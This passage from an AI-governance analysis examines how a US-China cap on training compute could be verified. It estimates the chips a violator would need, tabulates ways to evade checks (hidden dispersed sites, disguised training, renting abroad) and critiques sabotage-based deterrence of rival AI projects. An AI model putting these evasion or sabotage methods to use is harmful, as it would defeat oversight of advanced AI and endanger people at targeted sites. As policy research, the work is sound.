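Foreign chips leave records outside China. Nvidia publishes its revenue, the US government issues licences, and customs offices log shipments. These records can conflict, as they do over the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, but analysts can at least check them. For Huawei's chips, outsiders have to work from estimates of factory output, defect rates and memory supplies. Imported memory has been one of the more useful clues, but it will become less useful as the Chinese supplier CXMT replaces foreign stock.

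The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are probably the easiest to monitor, because the data centre's owner knows who is paying. US policy may now push some of that work back to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the restrictions work, they will slow Chinese developers but also move more training to places where Washington has less information.

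China's AI computing is dispersed, which makes it hard to monitor even if nobody intends to hide anything. Nearly 90 percent of it is outside the three best-documented campuses, much of it probably in buildings that look like ordinary data centres. Intelligence agencies surely know more than the public does, but they cannot easily share what they know with an international inspectorate, and other governments have no way to check it.

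A state operator can also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that refusal can itself count as a violation, as in nuclear inspections, but this applies only after a country has signed an agreement that says so. At present, private ownership gives outsiders more information. VNET and GDS have to publish accounts because their shares trade in the United States, while a carrier might disclose very little about a data centre it built with government bonds.

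Central control could also leave fewer independent witnesses. At a site like VNET's, the landlord and the tenant each have staff and records that inspectors could compare. A single state operator could choose everyone who worked at its sites. A Chinese employee who reported a violation to foreigners would also face severe punishment. However, this concern is limited because the state carriers own only a third of the country's data-centre capacity.

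### Working through a cap on training runs

Suppose China and the United States agreed that no developer would use more than 10^27 operations to train a model, about twice what xAI used for Grok 4. A violator would want to know how many chips it had to hide. If an H100 achieves 40 percent of its rated speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, in a year it performs:

0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 operations

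Reaching the cap in a year would then take:

10^27 ÷ (1.25 × 10^22) ≈ 80,000 H100s

That is almost exactly the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger. A verifier would therefore have to be confident that China had no undeclared campus of similar computing power.

Counting chips would not provide that confidence. A hidden site with 80,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 4 percent of China's official total, and the two official totals for June 2026 differ by more than 160,000. The site would use about 9 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The top of Epoch AI's range for that output is roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents above its central estimate, enough for six such sites.

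National power data would not help either. A site like Horinger draws around 200 megawatts at full load, including cooling, which is less than 0.02 percent of China's electricity use. Local data would reveal more, since such a site would account for about 15 percent of the electricity Ulanqab's data centres used in the first half of 2026. But its owner could build it beside an aluminium smelter, where a few hundred extra megawatts would be less noticeable.

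Satellites would have a good chance of finding a new campus of that size, but they would be much less likely to find the same chips spread across 20 sites. Each site would need about 8 megawatts for its computers, so it could pass for an ordinary data centre. Hiding the chips this way would give the violator slower training and a worse model, because nobody has publicly shown that 20 distant sites can train a leading model well. Better methods of training across sites would therefore help the national network but also make verification harder.

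The violator could instead use a declared site and claim that the chips were answering users' questions. VNET's campus can do about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in a year at the same 40 percent, so the secret run would use two-thirds of that capacity. If power meters measured the site's total work to within 10 percent, the error would be far too small to hide the run. At a much larger site, such as one the size of Colossus 2, a 10 percent error would cover nearly two capped runs. Inspectors would therefore need more accurate instruments at giant sites, even though those sites are easy to find.

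| Way to exceed the cap | Main check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a smaller run than the real one | Repeat samples of the training and compare results | The developer prepares false code or data that pass the test |
| Split one run into several | Trace each model back to earlier ones | The agreement doesn't define where one run ends |
| Disguise training as another job | Network taps and power meters | Taps are untested, and meters cannot identify the job |
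| Use an undeclared site | Satellites, chip records and informants | The chips are Chinese and spread over ordinary buildings |
| Rent chips in another country | Records of the landlord and chip seller | The host country has not joined the agreement |
| Combine several small violations | Set a lower limit for each check | More false alarms, and more inspections of legal work |

Evidence from these checks would often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding closer monitoring or a temporary halt at the site. A state operator could draw out each step for months, and the run needs only a year.

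The cap would also become less effective over time. Chips get faster and training methods more efficient, so a developer could eventually build a dangerous model with well below 10^27 operations. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot permanently stop developers from reaching a given level of ability. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced systems closely enough for governments to prepare defences before others can copy those systems.

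China could make a cap fairly credible if it declared its large sites, admitted inspectors and let them install meters and taps. The main remaining weakness would be hidden sites, which inspectors would have to find mostly through informants and intelligence.

### Sabotage as a substitute for inspection

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one country seemed close to AI that could give it lasting dominance, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would have strong reasons to stop the project. They could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoiled a training run, then attack power supplies or the data centre itself. Each country would expect this, so none would try to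 race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Besides threats against rival AI projects, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments make clear which projects would provoke a response and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. It also suggests inspections, because a country that can show its project is harmless gives its rivals less reason to attack.

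Large campuses make this kind of deterrence more plausible because they depend on a few substations and their cooling equipment stands outdoors, where it is easy to count and damage. Inner Mongolia's campuses are also far from the biggest cities. But neither country keeps much of its AI computing at any one site. VNET's campus has around 6 percent of China's, and Colossus 2 has about 5 percent of America's on a rough projection for the end of 2026. An attacker could stop one large training run much more easily than it could disable a country's AI industry.

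A national network would make even an attack on a data centre less effective. A 100-gigabit line can carry a copy of a trillion-parameter model in under three minutes. The full data needed to resume training is several times larger but could still reach another city within half an hour. If engineers made regular copies, an attack would destroy the machines and perhaps a few hours of work, and the developer could continue wherever the network had enough suitable chips. Finding those chips would be the hard part, since the best candidates are other large campuses. Some Chinese companies also train models in South-East Asia, where an attacker would have to strike a third country and perhaps an American-owned building.

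The comparison with nuclear weapons is seriously flawed, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the feared system existed. The decision to sabotage would rest on guesses about what was happening inside a building. A government could attack a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one because the advance came from a better algorithm and not from a bigger data centre. Deterrence through sabotage therefore requires much the same information as verification, but the government would have less access to it.

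Escalation is the other main objection. A missile strike on Ulanqab would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed state. Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington would risk it and so not be deterred, or they might believe the threat and prepare to strike first. Cyberattacks are less dangerous but less reliable, because defenders can repair the damage and separate important machines from outside networks. A country that expects sabotage also has good reason to bury, disperse and hide its data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

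Supporters can reply that even an uncertain threat can make a government cautious, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it. Both points are probably true. Baker and colleagues include cyber and physical attacks among the possible responses to a broken agreement, but hope these would deter violations and never be used. Sabotage is more credible as a last resort to back up an inspection system than as a replacement for one.

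### Where the US-China talks stand

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",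 Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

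According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange is the part of the talks closest to verification. Shared tests would help the two countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model, but would not reveal whether either had trained one in secret.

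Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. None of the methods for monitoring data centres could check this promise well, because a weapon can run on a few chips and the safeguard lies in its software and the orders given to its operators. Xi also called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), but Trump used the same gathering to oppose global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

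No public announcement appears to confirm that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The governments may have held it privately or treated the Shenzhen meeting as a substitute.

There is some Chinese interest in going further. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety testing modelled on the IAEA's work, but they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Graylin and colleagues also describe a proposal to begin with shared definitions of an incident and a common reporting format, following the example of the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid collisions. That agreement worked even though both sides expected to remain adversaries. Graylin thinks Chinese regulators would be more receptive to proposals about terrorists or criminals misusing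 AI than to proposals about losing control of it, although Xi's words in Shenzhen suggest that loss of control is at least open for discussion.

Graylin thinks Washington is a bigger obstacle because it lacks both the negotiators to reach a technical agreement and the political support to keep one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
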